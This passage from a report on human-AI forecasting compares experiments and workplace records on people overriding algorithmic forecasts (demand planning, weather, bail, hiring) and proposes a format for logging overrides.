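Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Limiting the size of adjustments also limits how much accuracy they can cost. If the machine's probability is exactly right, moving it by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while moving it by 40 adds 0.16.

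Researchers measure the weight a person gives to advice as how far they move from their first forecast towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 66 has given it a weight of 0.65. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system, and 0.55 to both a personal AI assistant and a human expert. The margins of error overlap widely, so the experiment does not show a clear preference for AI. Another calculation, which left out cases where the advice was close to the first forecast, gave lower weights of 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert.

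People who give the machine's forecast about the right weight on average may still use it badly, because the same average can come from very different behaviour. In the example at the start of this section, a person who always moved 65% of the way towards the machine would score 0.116, about as good as the best fixed average. A person who copied the machine on a random 65% of questions and ignored it on the rest would score 0.131, worse than the machine alone.

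*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people tell good advice from bad. It used more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and judgements about fake news. The AI systems were right 77% of the time.

The AI system disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of cases, and people switched to its answer in 34% of those cases. It disagreed and was wrong in 13% of cases, and people switched in 20% of those. People could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but switching corrected only about 7% of all decisions and spoiled about 3%. Accepting the AI answer every time would have corrected 21% and spoiled 13%, for a net gain nearly twice as large.

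Berger and colleagues propose another arrangement, in which the person and the AI system decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. It beat the usual arrangement, where the person decides after seeing the AI system's advice, in all ten datasets and by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI system in 71% of the disagreements where the AI system was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. On these figures, the net gain is about the same as from always accepting the AI system's answer, but the arrangement requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

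*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies this method to forecasts from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and ForecastBench, but first turns people's probabilities into yes-or-no answers. A forecast of 55% then counts the same as one of 95%, so the method cannot show whether combining people and machines improves calibration.

People sometimes accept wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's outputs on questions where it had low confidence, which were the questions where human judgement was supposed to help most. When the model was wrong, participants adopted its answer more often than not.

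A person can also mistake the machine's forecast for new evidence when it repeats what they already know. An MIT study described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* found that this can make the joint result worse. In a probability forecast, it would cause overconfidence, just as extremising does when the forecasts rest on the same evidence.

### A trial with newer models

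In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people forecast events with and without AI help, and also had the models forecast alone. Ming recruited people in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three, but each person gave their own forecast. Each team answered ten of 30 Polymarket questions, which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The assisted teams used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o or one of two small models.

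Ming sorted the assisted people into three groups afterwards, by how they had worked. The table gives Brier scores on the usual scale, with the combined score for all assisted people calculated from the three groups.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o, each alone | – | 0.046 |
| Average of the four models, each alone | – | 0.055 |
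| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| All assisted people | 42 | 0.136 |
| Assisted: mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Assisted: used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Assisted: reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |

On average, the assisted people did only slightly better than the unassisted ones and far worse than the models. Ming emphasises the last group, which scored better than any model alone, and writes that it matched or beat the market, but its score of 0.038 is slightly worse than the market's 0.035. The group also has only nine people, and because they were sorted afterwards, it is impossible to tell whether their way of working caused their good scores.

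People who reasoned back and forth scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. Among all assisted people, general cognitive ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (r = −0.10), although it clearly predicted accuracy among people working alone. The study had few participants and compared several traits, so these correlations are hypotheses to test in the next trial.

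Some of the data look odd. People who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, but even the weakest model scored 0.071, so they must have changed many answers or received different ones. The unassisted people's scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.01, much less than one would expect from people answering different sets of ten questions. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible for a squared error and suggests a fault in the scoring or data entry. Ming calls the trial preliminary and is preparing a larger one.

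The trial did not test a fixed average of human and model forecasts, but the averaging identity gives the disagreement needed for one to improve on the model. The unassisted people scored 0.092 worse than the average model. An equal average of the two would have beaten the model only if they typically disagreed by more than 43 points. Giving people a small weight could have helped if they typically disagreed by more than 30 points. When people forecast this much worse than the model, even a formula should give their forecasts little weight.

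### Combining groups of people with AI

Groups have better prospects, because averaging several people's answers removes some of their individual errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts tested groups of 2 to 16 and found that groups combining people and language models beat groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, but the people's answers varied more.

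If everyone in a group sees the same AI forecast before answering, the group's average can give that forecast too much weight. Suppose ten people and an AI system each have equally good, independent information. The ideal average would give the AI forecast a weight of one eleventh, or about 9%. If each person instead moves halfway towards the AI forecast before the group averages its answers, the AI forecast gets a weight of 50%.

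A working paper from the business school INSEAD, *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, proposes a correction that uses people's forecasts from before and after they saw the AI forecast. In the same example, suppose people's first forecasts average 40%, the AI forecast is 70% and the revised forecasts average 55%. The ideal combination is about 43%, so the correction would undo most of the revision. When people give the AI forecast too little weight, the correction moves the average towards the AI forecast. In three laboratory experiments, the method was at least as accurate as the AI system alone, the unassisted group and the simple average of assisted forecasts.

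### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares probability forecasts for the same events from a current model alone, people alone, people who can freely override the model, and a fixed average of human and model forecasts. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* comes closest to testing revision against averaging, but it used 2023 models and had the models, rather than people, revise their forecasts. Ming's trial used newer models but did not test averaging.

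The older experiments may also overstate the benefit of human involvement, because some of the machines were weaker than the people they worked with. These included the statistical models in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and GPT-4, which in an earlier test did worse than the median of a human crowd and no better than always saying 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues warned in 2024 that the benefit of keeping a person involved might be temporary. They compared forecasting with chess, where people could still improve on computers' play for about ten years before the computers became much stronger.

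Expert forecasters have not clearly reached that point. Wilson found Metaculus's Pros and the best bots almost equally accurate in summer 2026. However, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. When a person and a machine are equally accurate, the simple average of their forecasts has a better Brier score than either alone, by a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. A typical disagreement of 10 percentage points would improve the score by only 0.0025, and one of 20 points by 0.01.

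Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for superforecasters working with AI but reports no experiment testing the combination. Even if the combination is better, a fixed average of human and AI forecasts might provide most of the benefit without letting anyone change individual forecasts.

A single experiment comparing override with averaging could settle much of this. Each person would give a forecast, see the machine's forecast and then give a final one. Researchers could score all three, then calculate a fixed average of the person's first forecast and the machine's, using a weight chosen on earlier questions. The main difficulty is getting enough questions. If the squared errors of override and averaging typically differ by 0.1 on a question, detecting an average difference of 0.01 would take nearly 800 independent questions, compared with 30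 in Ming's trial.

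## Records of human override in working organisations

Companies, courts and weather services have long let staff change an algorithm's output, and some have recorded the results. Their records cover far more decisions than the experiments in the previous section, and the people making the changes were doing their normal jobs. But most of the algorithms were statistical models, and none was a language model. People have less to add to an AI system that searches the news, so the records are a better guide to how people behave when they can overrule a machine than to how much they could improve a current AI system's output.

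### Demand forecasts

Manufacturers and shops forecast each product's sales to decide how much to make or order. Software usually produces a first forecast from past sales. Planners then review it, often in a meeting with sales and marketing staff, and change it if they expect something unusual. If the company keeps both forecasts, anyone can later check which was closer to actual sales.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gave separate figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, and the retailer's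 changed 8% to 14% of their weekly ones. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| Companies | Change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
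| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but increased the average, because a minority of them were very bad. The average also makes downward changes look better, since a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of actual sales but too high by any amount. However, upward changes were also in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, and that result does not depend on how the error is measured.

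Planners got the direction right more often when they made larger changes to a forecast. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) suggests that planners need a good reason to risk a large change but often make small ones just to show that they are doing their job.

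A change in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it goes too far. If the software forecasts 600 units and 700 sell, raising the forecast to 750 reduces the error, but raising it to 850 increases it. About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went past the actual figure, and another third were in the wrong direction.

Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the changes cut the manufacturers' error by 3.6 percentage points. If upward changes had been banned, this average gain would have been about 9 points. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain with a ban at more than 20 points, but they average only over the forecasts that planners lowered.

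The retailer's planners often raised a forecast to a figure high enough that the shops would rarely run out, which helps explain why their upward changes look so inaccurate. Because they still called the figure a forecast, other managers could easily have mistaken it for expected sales. The same confusion can arise with probabilities if someone raises a 5% risk to 20% because the event would be damaging, without thinking it any more likely.

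The retailer's software was also easy to improve on. When planners lowered its forecasts, the average error fell from 40.9% to 28.5%, but using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have given an error of 24.5%.

### Later studies of demand planning

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward changes usually improved them. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Using a formula to correct the bias in planners' forecasts improved them.

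Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million daily forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer's stores in 2019. On average, planners who changed the forecasts did not improve their accuracy. Large upward changes were often inaccurate, while large downward changes were generally more accurate but less common.

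In two field experiments, reported in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) tested different levels of human involvement in machine-learning forecasts for about 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company supplied to a Chinese online retailer. People helped most with long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high.

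The other experiment, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), took place at a car-parts retailer. Overall, managers significantly reduced profit when they overrode a decision tool's choices. But they did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on those products.

### Weather forecasts

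Forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center use computer models to draw up their own rain forecasts. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared the forecasters' forecasts with the models' using the threat score. Among all places where at least an inch of rain was forecast for a day or fell that day, the threat score is the share where both happened.

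Over the two decades to 2012, the forecasters' scores for next-day forecasts were 20% to 40% better than those of two American models. The models improved quickly, but the forecasters improved too, because they were using the models. At its long-run rate of improvement, one of the models would have taken about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 level. A similar calculation for 2001 had given 14 years, so the human lead had barely shrunk. The forecasters' lead over the European weather centre's model was 5% to 15%.

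In 2012, an automatic, bias-corrected blend of many models did about as well as the forecasters, both for an inch of rain and for extreme falls of three inches. The forecasters' lead over the individual models may have come partly from timing. They issued their overnight forecasts three to seven hours after those models' results arrived, so they could use newer observations. The blend came out only one hour before the human forecast.

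When forecasters moved a maximum temperature forecast at least 8°F away from the statistical guidance they were given, they again generally improved it a lot, although they did not beat the best corrected blend on temperature either.

These measurements end in 2012, before AI weather models, and they do not test whether probabilities were calibrated. But the choice of comparison matters for language models too, because a person who improves on one run of a model may add nothing to a recalibrated average of ten runs.

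### Bail judges and the selection problem

A court learns whether a defendant released before trial misses a hearing or is arrested again, but it can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge detains ten people against an algorithm's advice, the court's records look the same whether the judge prevented ten arrests or none. This is the selection problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

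*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm was a simple points system based on factors such as age and criminal record. The 62 judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Their release rates ranged from about 70% to more than 95%. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) among the people released. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant were released. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how the algorithm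 would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, and the estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7%. These figures imply that about 9% of the people the judges detained would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and a one-point change would move the 9% by about six points.

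The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance), so luck alone does not explain the differences between judges.

The data were too noisy to pick out the best judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues compared a larger "high-skill" group with the rest. This group included every judge with less than a 90% estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm, so some of them probably were worse. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seemed to use other information differently.

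In a survey, the high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After someone on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but years of experience and political affiliation made no clear difference.

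### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring has the same selection problem, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that used an online test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. The rating somewhat predicted how long workers stayed. The jobs typically lasted about 99 days, and among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

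Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner, even after adjusting for the ratings of the people who had applied. In the companies that measured hourly output, there was no sign that these workers produced more. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

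The data do not include job offers, so if a manager's green applicants all turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception. Because the study compares managers' overall records, it also cannot show which individual exceptions were mistakes.

### Keeping a record of overrides

Forecasting and betting largely avoid the selection problem. An election has a result whether or not someone changed the forecast, and a contract settles whether or not the bettor bought it. An organisation can therefore score every override, as long as it keeps the machine's original forecast.

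Sales forecasts are a partial exception. If a planner lowers a forecast and the shop orders too little, the shop cannot sell more than it stocked, so the low forecast will look right. This may explain some of the apparent success of downward changes.

In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reason for each change to a forecast, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. *Against Your Better Judgment*, which also draws on the survey, recommends that organisations limit changes, require managers to justify them in writing and check the results.

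An override log for probability forecasts needs to include the exact question, the machine's forecast and model version, the person's forecast, the time of each forecast, and the reason for the override, written before the outcome is known. The table shows three invented entries with their Brier scores.

| Machine | Person | Reason | Event happened? | Machine's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
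| 30% | 60% | Supplier phoned about a delay | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 70% | Seemed too confident | Yes | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 25% | Same thing happened last month | No | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The person improved the average score by about 0.08, entirely because of the first entry, where they had information that the machine lacked. With enough entries, grouping them by reason, size and direction would show which kinds of override to keep.

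The log should also include forecasts that the reviewer left unchanged, since these show which errors the reviewer missed. If news arrives between the machine's forecast and the override, someone should run the machine again, or the reviewer will get credit for having newer information. If reviewers write down their own forecast before seeing the machine's, the organisation can compare their overrides with a fixed-weight average of the two forecasts.

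Small overrides take a long time to evaluate. Suppose the machine gives a probability m and the person correctly changes it to h. The expected improvement in the Brier score is (h − m)². To detect it as reliably as in the earlier calculation for betting records, an organisation needs roughly

n = 31 × h(1 − h)/(h − m)²

independent overrides. When h is 50%, that is about 780 overrides of ten percentage points, but only 87 of thirty points.

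Where a person can veto an agent's bets, the log should also include the stake and the price available for the whole order. If someone stops an agent from buying 100 contracts at 40 cents, the veto costs $60 in lost profit if the event happens and saves $40 if it does not. The accounts in *Prediction Arena* contain no such record because nobody could veto a trade.

Vetoes that stop technical errors belong in a separate category. For example, a KellyBench agent bet 98% of its bankroll through a garbled command, which a person could have blocked without having any opinion about the match.
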